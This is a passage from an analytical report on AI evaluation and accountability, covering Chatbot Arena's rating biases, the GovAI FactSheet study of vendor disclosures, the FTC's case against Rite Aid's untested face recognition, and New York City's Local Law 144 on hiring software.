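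Voters also respond to things other than the quality of the answer. Arena adjusts its ratings for style so that a model gains less from features such as length. In May 2026 it corrected for two more biases in battles that began partway through an ordinary chat. Voters tended to favour the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if one from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat.

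Arena has found similar faults in its newer ranking of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Its "steerability" score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right the first time earned none. Another score measured how quickly a model recovered from errors on the command line, which also left out models that made no errors. Arena replaced the two measures in September and October 2026, about four months after launching the agent ranking, and many models changed places after the second replacement. Arena deserves credit for explaining the faults publicly. But both measures counted the wrong thing, and a developer could have trained a model to do well on either one without making it more useful.

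Each problem needs a different check. If a company's score was high by luck, it should fall when new voters judge the same model. If the model had seen the questions, its score should fall on new questions of the same kind. If the test measures the wrong thing, the score may stay high in both checks, so the tester has to compare it with how well people do their actual work with the model.

### What a score can still support

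Large differences in scores are still informative. The released Maverick scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, while the best model on Epoch's list now scores 96%. Selecting the best score from several equally good models could not produce that gap, although it may reflect ability at puzzles more than at office work. An Arena score is also reasonable evidence of which of two models people prefer for everyday questions, if the lead is well outside the margin of error and the votes were cast after release. It is weak evidence for choosing between models ranked close together, and almost no evidence for uses that Arena's visitors rarely try.

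A developer can pick its three best benchmarks for a launch announcement, but it can't remove the bad results when independent testers such as Epoch report a model's scores on many tests together. Epoch's figures for Maverick included the 0% as well as a respectable 73% on difficult mathematics problems.

Other testers use held-out tests, keeping the questions secret, running the models themselves and publishing only the scores. This makes it much harder for a developer to train on the questions, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes and have to trust the organisation that wrote them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of private evaluation, gives Scale AI's leaderboard as an example. Scale also sells developers human work for improving their models, according to The Next Web, so some of the companies it tests are its customers.

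Test questions are hard to keep secret when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the tester has to send the questions there and the developer could keep them. Testers can forbid this by contract or replace the questions regularly. They also need to limit the number of attempts, because a developer that submits 27 equally good variants to a secret test and publishes only the best score gains the same two standard errors as on a public test.

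A company choosing a model for its own work can avoid most of these problems by running its own test. Its staff could pick 400 typical tasks before seeing any answers, then judge two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The standard error of the win rate would be about 2.5 percentage points, so a model that won 60% of the comparisons would almost certainly be the one they preferred for that work. They would still need to check separately whether the answers were correct.

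## The GovAI FactSheet: what vendors tell government buyers

The GovAI FactSheet is a form that US cities, counties and states use when they buy AI. The vendor fills it in and can choose whether to give a score at all, a wider choice than on Chatbot Arena, where a developer can choose which score to publish. No outside authority approves most of the AI products these governments buy, from permit checkers to chatbots for residents, so the vendor's own description may be the most detailed evidence a city sees.

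### From model cards to a form for vendors

The FactSheet grew out of two proposals for voluntary documentation. In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. It would record who collected the data, how they collected it and which uses it suits. A year later Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards for trained models. A model card gives the model's intended uses, the data used to test it and its results for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor results for a minority. Developers write these documents themselves, and nobody has to check them. The system cards that frontier developers publish are longer documents of the same kind.

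IBM researchers adapted the idea for companies that sell AI, and San José, California, based a form for its own vendors on IBM's work. Vendors were still hesitant to explain how their products used data, and other governments had the same problem, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. About 50 agencies met in November 2023 to form the GovAI Coalition, which published the FactSheet the following March. By April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members in over 900 agencies, as Andrews (2026) reports in *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*.

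The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is a form made up of open-ended questions. Vendors must say how they trained the system, what data they tested it on, how well it currently performs, what biases it has and when it works badly. They must also say whether anyone has studied its accuracy or its effects on different groups, and whether the agency may read the study. The form requires no minimum level of testing and sets no format for the answers.

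The GovAI Coalition compares the FactSheet to "nutrition facts". US law specifies what food companies must measure and in which units, so a shopper can compare two cereals, but two chatbot vendors can answer the FactSheet's performance question with figures that measure different things. San José's earlier form, the *Vendor FactSheet for Algorithmic Systems*, was stricter in that it included an instruction to specify whether vendors had calculated their scores on their training data. The coalition's form has no direct question about this.

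### What 39 FactSheets contained

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed FactSheets, each with 23 questions by their count. Two of the researchers scored the answers on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and settled disagreements by discussion. Answers with little or no relevant information got 1, and specific answers got 3. The team also interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. They took part in coalition meetings as volunteers but did not treat the meetings as data.

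| Subject | What the vendors disclosed | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and its limits | 16 of 39 got the top score | Clear descriptions, such as a tool to support permit reviews |
| Training data | 22 got the lowest score, 10 the middle and 7 the top | "collected with proprietary methods" |
| Performance | 21 gave no results, and none got the top score | "high accuracy" |
| Test data | Usually only a label, and never a public dataset | "internal" or "proprietary" |
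| Affected groups | No count published; vendors rarely said whom their data represented | Bias handled by "a mandatory human review process" |
| Known limits | No separate count published | Results "totally depend on the use case" |

Of the 21 FactSheets without performance results, 18 named a measure but gave no number for it. (The paper also gives the number with the lowest performance score as 22.) Most vendors got the lowest score for governance too. Many left the box for their responsible AI policies blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was still "in progress".

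Even when a vendor reports a number, a buyer may learn little from it. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If it had tested 50 questions, the true figure could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. The questions might also have been much easier than those residents ask. For a system that looks for something rare, accuracy can be almost meaningless. If one house in 20 breaks a city's maintenance rules, a program that never flags a house is 95% accurate.

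Other vendors reported benefits to the customer instead of errors, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". That figure is useful to a city, but it doesn't show how many of the resulting reports contain mistakes.

The vendor of a chatbot for office staff gave one of the more informative answers. It defined its measure, reported a current score of 79.5% and admitted that its target was 90%. The answer got only 2 out of 3 because the vendor did not explain how it had run the test. An inexperienced buyer might prefer a rival that claimed "high accuracy", even though 79.5% could be the better result.

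The study measured how much vendors wrote, not how good their products were. It also covered only vendors that had chosen to take part in a coalition devoted to disclosure. Vendors that stay away probably disclose less, although a well-known company may stay away because it doesn't need the publicity.

### Why vendors say little

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they worried about competitors seeing their answers. An earlier version of the form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, warned that answers "may be made publicly available", and anyone can request many government documents under public records laws. One vendor feared that an answer "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another did not want to describe its methods because "that's our edge".

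The risk of rivals copying a product is a good reason to keep prompts and training techniques private, but a much weaker one for leaving out test results. Knowing that a chatbot correctly answered 430 of 500 questions about parking permits doesn't enable a rival to copy it.

Legal risk also discourages detail. As with Evolv's slogans, a vague claim such as "high accuracy" is harder to disprove than "90%".

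Many vendors also build their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and cannot say what data it was trained on. They are right that the form assumes more knowledge than they have, but they can still test a finished chatbot on a city's questions. Some vendors used their position in the supply chain to disclaim responsibility, writing that performance depended on the customer's data or prompts.

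Kuehnert and colleagues briefly mention two further reasons: vendors are unsure how readers will interpret their answers, and they gain little from giving detail. In practice a vendor has to submit a FactSheet to join the coalition, but the coalition mainly checks whether the form is complete, so vague answers are enough to meet the requirement.

### Why buyers do not press them

Since the coalition does not judge whether vendors' answers are accurate, each agency has to interpret them itself, and many lack the staff to do it. Some of the agency employees interviewed wanted details of training data and bias, but a finance specialist in a small city said, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how the product solved the problem. That is a reasonable priority, but buyers need some measure of how often a product fails to tell whether it solves the problem.

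Agencies often fall back on certificates such as SOC 2, which covers how a company protects data. A chatbot can keep residents' data secure and still give them the wrong deadline for a benefit application.

Larger governments have similar difficulties. Many state AI officials lack staff, money and authority, according to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026). Federal purchasing rules issued in December 2025 also let vendors evaluate themselves, as Hickok (2026) points out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*.

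### Why good sellers should disclose

Economic theory gives a reason to expect fuller answers. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers who can prove their quality at no cost will do so, even if no law requires it. Suppose five vendors sell chatbots that answer 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of questions correctly, and buyers pay in proportion to the accuracy they expect.

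1. If all five are silent, buyers expect the average, 70%. The vendors at 80% and 90% can charge more by proving their scores.
2. The three silent products now average 60%, so the vendor at 70% gains by disclosing too.
3. The last two average 55%, so the vendor at 60% discloses.
4. Only the vendor at 50% has nothing to gain, and buyers can infer that a silent vendor has the worst product.

Economists call this process unraveling, and it would keep good sellers in Akerlof's used-car market. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists the assumptions behind it: disclosure costs nothing, sellers know their own quality, and buyers can verify the claims and draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence. The FactSheet study gives reason to doubt all of these.

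A cost of disclosure keeps the worst sellers silent. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosure costs $c$ on the same scale. If every vendor below a threshold $t$ stays silent, their products are worth $t/2$ on average. A vendor exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way, so

$$t - c = \frac{t}{2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad t = 2c$$

If disclosure costs 10, the bottom fifth of vendors stay silent, and if it costs 50, nobody discloses. Of the FactSheets, 54% give no performance results. For that share of vendors to stay silent, the cost would have to be 27, more than a quarter of the value of the best possible product. That seems too much for writing down a test result, though running a proper test could be expensive for a company with five employees.

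Silence is easier to explain if some vendors have never tested their products. Suppose disclosure is free, but a share $q$ of vendors have no results and cannot prove it. A vendor with a poor result can then pass for one that never ran a test. With quality again spread evenly from 0 to 100, vendors that have tested stay silent below

$$t = 100 \times \frac{\sqrt{q}}{1+\sqrt{q}}$$

and the total share of silent vendors is $\sqrt{q}$. If only 29% had never run a test, 54% would be silent. These figures only illustrate the effect, because Kuehnert and colleagues did not establish how many vendors had results they chose not to share.

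Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) combine the two explanations in *Random Disclosure Costs*. In their model, each seller has a private cost of disclosure, which is infinite if the seller has no information. A seller discloses only if its product's quality minus that cost is at least the price buyers pay when a seller discloses nothing. Buyers can't observe the cost, so they can't tell why a seller is silent. Similarly, a city that sees a blank box for training data can't tell whether the vendor is hiding something or is using a model whose developer never told the vendor what data it was trained on.

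Verification is probably the weakest point. Unraveling works only if a bad seller cannot make the same claim as a good one, but any vendor can report 90% on "internal" data that nobody else has seen. The FTC could ask for the evidence only after the buyer has had to decide.

Buyers also trust silent sellers too much, as Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) found in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*. In their experiment with 324 people, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and receivers for more accurate ones. In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should reveal it. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 did, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet, which paid off because receivers guessed too high.

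Receivers learned to distrust silence only when they saw the true number after each of the 45 rounds. General statistics about how often senders had stayed silent were not enough. A city that buys one chatbot every few years gets far less feedback, and it never learns how the products it rejected would have performed.

Disclosure can also fail when buyers don't understand it. *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers* (Fishman and Hagerty, 2003) shows that sellers may not volunteer information if too few customers would understand it, and that requiring disclosure by law then helps at least some customers. This fits the FactSheet well, since agencies struggle to judge technical answers. But a duty to publish existing results can discourage testing. Dranove and Jin describe research suggesting that a drug company might study side effects less if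 it had to disclose everything it found. A rule for AI vendors would therefore need to require testing as well as disclosure.

The theory therefore gives a buyer little reason to treat a blank box as proof of a bad product. Rejecting every vendor that gave no performance results would have eliminated more than half of those in the study, perhaps including some good ones. A buyer would do better to ask why the box is blank.

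### The FactSheet as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues found that some agencies already use the form this way. One agency employee said a vendor had given an honest but imperfect answer because it knew the question "wasn't a 'gotcha'", and the two sides then worked to improve the system. A vendor said that, in its experience, companies that shared more with state and local governments had better opportunities. The researchers conclude that the form is more useful for starting such relationships than for judging products.

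This is plausible, since a city can use even a poor answer to decide what to ask next. If a vendor says that human review controls bias, the city can ask who reviews the outputs, how many they check and how often they overrule the system. A vendor may also say more in a meeting than on a public form.

However, the evidence for the benefit is weaker than the evidence for the gaps. It comes from interviews, and the researchers found many of the interviewees through the coalition, whose leaders were partners in the study. Nobody measured whether these conversations with vendors produced better information or better purchases. The conversations also take time that a small city may not have, and a friendly relationship with a vendor can make it harder to reject a product.

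The researchers advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate solely on FactSheets. In interviews, they had explored a "GovAI Stamp of Approval", with higher-level badges for better answers. Such a badge would reward vendors for writing good descriptions, but buyers would probably take it as a sign of a good product.

### What a buyer can demand instead

The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls purchasing "the first line of defense" for responsible AI in government. For many of these products, the purchasing office may also be the only body that can reject them before they are used. The office has the most power while vendors are still competing, and the D.C. government's *AI Procurement Handbook* brings in the FactSheet at that stage.

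The most informative thing a buyer can demand is a trial on its own data. A city could run a permit checker on old applications whose faults its staff already know, without letting the results affect anyone. This is a form of external validation, and the trial needs enough cases. If a system makes no errors in $n$ randomly chosen cases, its true error rate is probably below about $3/n$. A chatbot that answers 300 typical questions correctly probably has an error rate below about 1%. But if only 30 of those questions were in Vietnamese, its error rate for Vietnamese speakers could be as high as 10%. Staff also have to check every answer, and the result applies only to the version they tested.

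Agencies can share this work. CAI, a contractor, reports in *New York counties navigate AI adoption with the GovAI Trustmark dashboard* that the state's counties began pooling their evaluations of AI tools in 2026. The GovAI Coalition has also planned a registry where agencies can report their experience with a vendor's AI without vendors seeing the reports. Shared reports would give buyers some of the feedback they now lack, although a tool that works in one county may fail in another.

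A warranty in the contract can make a vendor's claim more believable because it costs a vendor more if its product is likely to fail. Suppose a vendor promises to refund $100,000 if its product falls below an agreed accuracy. The promise costs the vendor $5,000 on average if the product has a 5% chance of failing, and $60,000 if the chance is 60%. The coalition published standard contract clauses along with the FactSheet (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A city could also make the vendor's FactSheet answers part of the contract, so that a false answer would be a breach.

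Dranove and Jin note that warranties are rare for services whose quality customers can't judge even after using them. A promise of "90% accuracy" is of little use unless the contract also specifies who will test the product, on which cases and how often. It should also require another test when the vendor changes the model. Some vendors disclaim any promise of accuracy, as the supplier of Rite Aid's face recognition did.

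An independent audit can go deeper than a trial because the auditor may see the training data and the vendor's internal tests under a confidentiality agreement. The agreement also addresses much of the worry about revealing information to competitors. But auditing methods are still immature. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few resources for evaluating AI cover both how people build and deploy a system and what outcomes it produces.

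Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. Dranove and Jin describe how bond issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. Car inspectors can attract customers by passing cars that should fail an emissions test, so some authorities test the inspectors anonymously. If AI vendors hire their own auditors, they can look for a lenient one, much as developers on Chatbot Arena could look for their best score. A group of cities could avoid this by choosing the auditor and sharing the fee, and could occasionally test the auditor with a system that has known faults.

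## Rite Aid's face recognition: a user that did not test for errors

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters from about October 2012 until July 2020. Its first vendor refused in the contract to promise that the technology was accurate. According to the FTC, which sued in December 2023, Rite Aid never tested its accuracy. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them.

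### From a photo to an alert

The FTC's (2023) complaint describes a system that ran in hundreds of stores, most of them in and around cities such as New York, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Detroit. Rite Aid built a watchlist of "persons of interest", such as people it believed had stolen or tried to steal from a store. The list had at least tens of thousands of entries, and Rite Aid generally kept the photos indefinitely. It trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible".

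Many of the photos were poor. Staff took stills from security cameras, photographed people with mobile phones and sometimes photographed a driving licence or a video screen. Rite Aid's photo standards included uniform lighting, both ears visible and no glasses, but staff regularly ignored them. One employee told a vendor that most pictures from the face recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many thefts happened at night, when the cameras worked worst.

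The cameras were meant to photograph everyone who came in. Software compared each face with the watchlist and calculated a confidence score for each possible match. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received an alert on their phones with both pictures and an instruction. For most watchlist entries the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the score, so an employee could not tell a strong match from one that had barely passed.

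Rite Aid told employees to act only if they believed the match was correct, but it did not teach them how to compare faces. The training, meant to last one to two hours, mostly covered how to use the software, and Rite Aid rarely checked that anyone had taken it. Employees were also supposed to call out the name in the watchlist entry before asking someone to leave, but most entries had no name. When employees were instructed in an alert only to observe a customer or offer service, they recorded asking the customer to leave more often than they recorded observing.

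### Matches that could not be right

Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees recorded thousands of false matches, even though they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of all alerts. Other errors were obvious from the alerts' locations. In one five-day period, one photo set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. Another photo, added by staff in the Bronx in May 2020, set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of all alerts in that period. Over 99% of that photo's alerts came from in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of its alerts, in each case a bad match, but Rite Aid left the photo on the watchlist.

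These figures do not give the system's error rate. Employees may have been more likely to record an outcome when a match was plainly wrong, and many shoppers wore masks from the spring of 2020, so those months may not be typical. But even without an error rate, Rite Aid could have seen that matches placing one person in 130 stores within five days could not all be correct.

Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. The girl was so distraught that her mother missed work. In another store they called the police on a Black woman whom the software had matched to a photo of what employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They followed other shoppers, accused them of theft in front of their children or employers, or sent them away without their medicine.

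### Why a longer watchlist causes more false matches

A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner compares a face with one stored face. Rite Aid's system searched a whole watchlist, which gave it many more chances to make a mistake. Suppose comparing a shopper with a stranger's photo produces a false match with probability $p$. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that an innocent shopper matches at least one of $N$ photos is

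$$1-(1-p)^N \approx Np \quad \text{when } Np \text{ is small}$$

With $p$ at one in a million, a watchlist of 1,000 people would wrongly flag 0.1% of innocent shoppers, and one of 30,000 would flag about 3%. In a store with 1,000 innocent visitors a day, the smaller list would produce about one false alert a day and the larger about 30. Rite Aid's push for more entries therefore also raised its false-alarm rate. It gained little by comparing shoppers in Los Angeles with someone seen in the Bronx, since few shoplifters travel that far to steal. Searching only for people seen at nearby stores would have removed many of these errors while missing very few real matches.

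In practice $p$ also varies from photo to photo. A blurred or badly lit face can resemble many people, which probably explains why one entry produced a twentieth of all alerts.

### What nobody tested

The first vendor's contract made "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability" of the face recognition, and disclaimed responsibility for any misidentification. The FTC says Rite Aid did not ask this vendor whether anyone had tested the product. Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few stores but did not measure how often matches were false. When it changed vendors, it again asked for no test results. The second vendor's alerts warned that a match was only "PROBABLE" and advised discretion.

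After the pilot, an internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". It did not mention the risk to shoppers whom the software mistook for thieves.

In its disclaimer, the first vendor declined responsibility for errors, which left Rite Aid to check for them. Such disclaimers are common in software contracts and do not prove that a product is bad. The disclaimer could settle only which of the two companies would pay for a mistake, and shoppers were not party to the contract.

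Rite Aid could have run a first test cheaply by having 300 employees who were not on the watchlist walk past the cameras. At a false-match rate of 3%, the test would have produced about nine false alerts, and Rite Aid would have known it had a problem before sending anyone to confront a customer.

### Who bore the errors

About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in other areas. A store in these other areas was therefore about six times as likely as the rest to have the system. Rite Aid gave priority to what it called "urban" areas and to stores along public transport routes. It may have chosen them because of theft, but the FTC says it never considered how the choice would affect different racial groups.

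The evidence that the software also made more mistakes with some groups is less direct. The FTC found that alerts were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian, and when the name on the watchlist was typically a woman's. Low-scoring alerts were more often false. But the FTC did not publish false-match rates by group, and worse cameras or lighting could explain some of the difference between areas. *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2023), issued by a member of the FTC at the time, cites a 2019 government study that found differences between demographic groups in most of the algorithms it tested. That supports the FTC's account of Rite Aid's system, though algorithms have improved since.

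Shoppers could do little about false matches because Rite Aid did not tell them about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it to customers or the media. A shopper whom staff asked to leave might not learn that the system had flagged them, which photo they had supposedly matched, or whom to ask for a correction. The same false match could happen again on their next visit.

### How an average hides the problem

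Even if Rite Aid had asked for an accuracy figure, an average could have misled it. Suppose innocent shoppers from two groups, A and B, make 100,000 visits to a chain's stores, and the software makes five times as many mistakes with group B as with group A.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent visits | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| False-match rate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.18% |
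| False matches | 80 | 100 | 180 |

Group B makes a fifth of the visits but receives more than half of the false matches. The vendor could still truthfully say that its product clears more than 99.8% of innocent visitors.

The average also depends on where the chain installs the cameras. If it puts them in stores where group B makes 60% of the visits, the same software produces 340 false matches per 100,000 visits, 300 of them for people in group B. The vendor's figure of 0.18% would then be just over half the actual rate of 0.34%.

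The burden is also uneven within each group. The system compares a regular customer's face with the same photos on every visit, so a person who resembles someone on the watchlist may be stopped repeatedly, while most people never notice the cameras.

### The three-part test for an unfair practice

Rite Aid had made no claim to shoppers about how well the system worked, so the FTC could not easily treat this as false advertising, as it did with Evolv. It instead used the ban on unfair practices, which can apply to a deployer that has advertised nothing. The FTC had applied that ban so broadly in the 1970s that Congress objected. In 1980 the agency issued a policy statement with a narrower test, based on weighing harms against benefits, and Congress wrote the test into law in 1994. The statement explains the test's three conditions, all of which a practice must meet to count as unfair.

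1. *It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury.* Losing money is the usual example, and health and safety risks can also count. A small harm to many people may be enough, as may a significant risk of concrete harm. Emotional harm alone ordinarily is not. That makes humiliation a weak basis for a case, but Rite Aid's employees also searched people, called the police on them and kept them from buying medicine.
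2. *Consumers cannot reasonably avoid it.* The FTC normally expects people to protect themselves by shopping elsewhere. Rite Aid's customers could not do that because they did not know about the system. Even a sign at the door would have been only a partial answer, since nobody knows whether they resemble a stranger on a watchlist, and a patient may have just one pharmacy nearby.
3. *Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.* Less theft can mean lower prices and safer staff. In its complaint, the FTC dismissed such benefits in one sentence and gave no figures.

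The third condition is easier to meet than that one sentence suggests. The FTC objected to Rite Aid's using face recognition without reasonable precautions, not to all use of it in shops, so the benefit to weigh is mainly the money Rite Aid saved by not testing the system, training its staff or deleting bad photos. A chain that took those precautions would still catch many of the same shoplifters. It might miss a few, for example after raising its match threshold, but that is a small loss compared with ejecting innocent customers.

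Bedoya reads the law as requiring companies that automate important decisions about people to take reasonable steps to identify and prevent foreseeable harm, which in practice amounts to a duty to test. But this was one commissioner's view, and a settlement does not bind courts in other cases. The statute sets no limit on false matches and does not define how much testing is reasonable, so a company that tests a little can defend itself more easily than Rite Aid, which allegedly did not test at all.

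### The order as a model assessment

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores or online for five years. It also required Rite Aid to delete the photos it had collected and any models built from them. The order includes no fine and no compensation for shoppers. The most useful part for other companies is the list of requirements Rite Aid must meet before using face recognition after the ban, or any other biometric surveillance during it.

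| Step | What the order requires | What Rite Aid had done, according to the FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | A written assessment of the risks and a test under realistic store conditions, both repeated every year | No accuracy test, even during the pilot |
| Tests by group | Measuring whether error rates differ by race, sex, age or disability, alone or in combination | None |
| Images | Quality standards, a reasonable basis for every entry, and a monthly review to remove photos linked to two or more errors | Had standards but often ignored them |
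| Staff training | Yearly lessons on judging matches and photos, and on people's tendency to trust a machine | One to two hours, mostly on using the software |
| Notice | Signs in stores, and written notice to people on the watchlist or people harmed by an alert, with exceptions for safety | Told employees to keep the system secret |
| Complaints | A confirmation within seven days and an answer within 30 days after that | Received complaints but kept using the system |
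| Stopping | No use without sound scientific evidence that matches are likely to be accurate, or if serious risks remain | Stopped only when it learned that press coverage was imminent |

Several of these rules would have caught particular failures. Under the monthly review, for example, Rite Aid would have removed the Bronx photo within weeks. The test must also cover the employees who respond to alerts. Testers must check matches against other evidence, such as identity documents, so a company can't count a match as correct just because an employee agreed with it.

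Testing by group is the hardest step to do well. The order requires testing for any "statistically significant" difference, but a small test will rarely find one. A trial with 200 people from each group would produce, on average, about one false match across both groups at the example's rates of 0.1% and 0.5%. Rite Aid could then truthfully report no significant difference. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap, it would need roughly 3,000 people from each group, all of whom must consent. A large chain could manage this, perhaps by sharing the work with other retailers, but a single shop could not. The order would be stronger if it required a company to report how large a difference its test could have missed.

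Rite Aid would also have done this testing itself. The order does not require an outside assessor for face recognition, although it requires one to examine the company's data security every two years because the FTC had also accused Rite Aid of breaking a 2010 order on that subject. Bedoya called the order a "baseline" and said that future offenders should be ready to accept an independent assessor.

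Rite Aid went bankrupt again in 2025 and closed its last stores that October, so it will probably never carry out the assessment.

### Rite Aid's reply

Rite Aid said it respected the inquiry but added, "we fundamentally disagree with the facial recognition allegations", according to WITF's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years* (2023). VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years* reports that the company described the system as a pilot programme in a limited number of stores and said it had ended the programme more than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating.

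The point about the number of stores is fair. Alerts about one photo went to 130 stores, a majority of those with the system, so the system was probably running in fewer than 300 stores at that time, and the chain still had more than 2,000 in 2023. But "pilot" is a poor description of a programme that lasted almost eight years and used two vendors. A pilot is also meant to show whether something works, and Rite Aid did not record the results.

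The timing is also a weaker defense for Rite Aid than it appears. The company may well have stopped using face recognition before the investigation, but the FTC alleges that it did so because of impending press coverage, after years of customer complaints.

### Face recognition in shops in 2025 and 2026

Similar mistakes have continued in Britain, where several chains use Facewatch's face recognition system. The supermarket chain Sainsbury's has face recognition in 200 stores, according to *Biometrics* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells such software. *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, describes how staff at a London branch took Warren Rajah's shopping and told him to leave. Sainsbury's said the alert was for someone else and staff had approached "the wrong person". It apologised and offered him a £75 voucher. Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport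 and a photo of his face to establish that he was not on the watchlist.

In April 2025, staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff told Byron Long that he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. Security footage confirmed that he had bought one packet of cat treats and paid for it. The software may have recognised him correctly, in which case the mistake was putting him on the watchlist. Facewatch blamed human error in both cases.

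In August 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's in Manchester accused a man of theft seconds after he walked in. Gondola's *Vals alarm bij Sainsbury's* reports that the face recognition system had confused him with a suspect. Sostav.ru's *Британский магазин приостановил ИИ-распознавание лиц после обвинения покупателя в краже* (2026), apparently about the same incident, reports that the shop suspended the system but said the alert was correct and an employee had mishandled it.

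Shops are right to separate these causes, because a better algorithm would not have helped Rajah or Long. But "human error" is a weak defence for a company that chose to have employees confront people because of an alert. Testing the software alone would miss both mistakes. The Rite Aid order covers them by requiring a reasonable basis for every watchlist entry and a yearly review of how staff respond to alerts.

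British shoppers have more rights than Rite Aid's customers did. CaraComp explains that they can ask a shop for the data it holds on them and complain to the data protection regulator. Data protection law also requires companies to assess the risks before using biometric data in ways likely to endanger people's rights. But WinFuture's *Ladendiebstahl* (2026) reports that innocent people still struggle to get off the watchlists.

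The order binds only Rite Aid. Other retailers can use it as a checklist, but it does not require them to assess their systems or publish the results, so shoppers in the United States usually cannot find out whether a store has tested its face recognition system.

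## Hiring software in New York City and the EU: those covered judge whether the law applies

Rite Aid had to plan tests of its face recognition only after the FTC sued. In New York City, employers that screen applicants with certain software must have an outsider test it for bias every year and must publish the results, whether or not anyone has complained. But each employer decides whether the law covers its software. The EU's AI Act, which classifies hiring as a high-risk use, leaves a similar decision to the vendor. Its main duties for hiring tools do not start until December 2027.

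### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to any "automated employment decision tool" that an employer or employment agency uses to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and has enforced them since July 2023. An employer has three main duties.

1. *A yearly bias audit.* An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial stake in either, or have helped to develop, sell or use the tool.
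2. *Publication.* Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website.
3. *Notice.* At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

Applicants may ask the employer to assess them in another way, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to agree. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer can also post one general notice in the jobs section of its website, so many applicants will probably never see it.

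A first violation costs up to $500, and each later one costs between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so the fines for using one tool come to at most $547,500 a year. Failing to notify applicants counts separately and could raise the total. Only the employer has to pay. The vendor is not responsible for the audit, although it usually trained the model and has much of the information an auditor needs.

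### How an employer can place itself outside the law

The law covers a tool only if it produces a simple output, such as a score or ranking, and the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, this happens only when the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence had supported.

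If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision, and gives a phone call and a manager's reading of the résumé 30% each, the law covers the software. If the employer gives each factor a third, the law does not cover it, even though the model is the same and may lead the employer to reject mostly the same people. Few employers use fixed weights, though. A manager who sees a score of 35 out of 100 before reading the résumé may be strongly influenced by the score without knowing it, and the employer can sincerely describe the score as one factor among several.

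*New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, an article by the law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that employers can properly say the city's law does not cover them as long as human managers play the predominant role. The article describes proposed state laws that would close this gap and let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors. The city's law also leaves out software that searches a résumé database for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a job.

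Limiting the definition makes sense because a law covering any software with any influence on hiring would include nearly every application website. But outsiders can't observe how much weight a manager gives a score. It would be easier to check what the software does, such as whether it scores or ranks applicants at all.

### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to compare how often the tool selects people from different groups:

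$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

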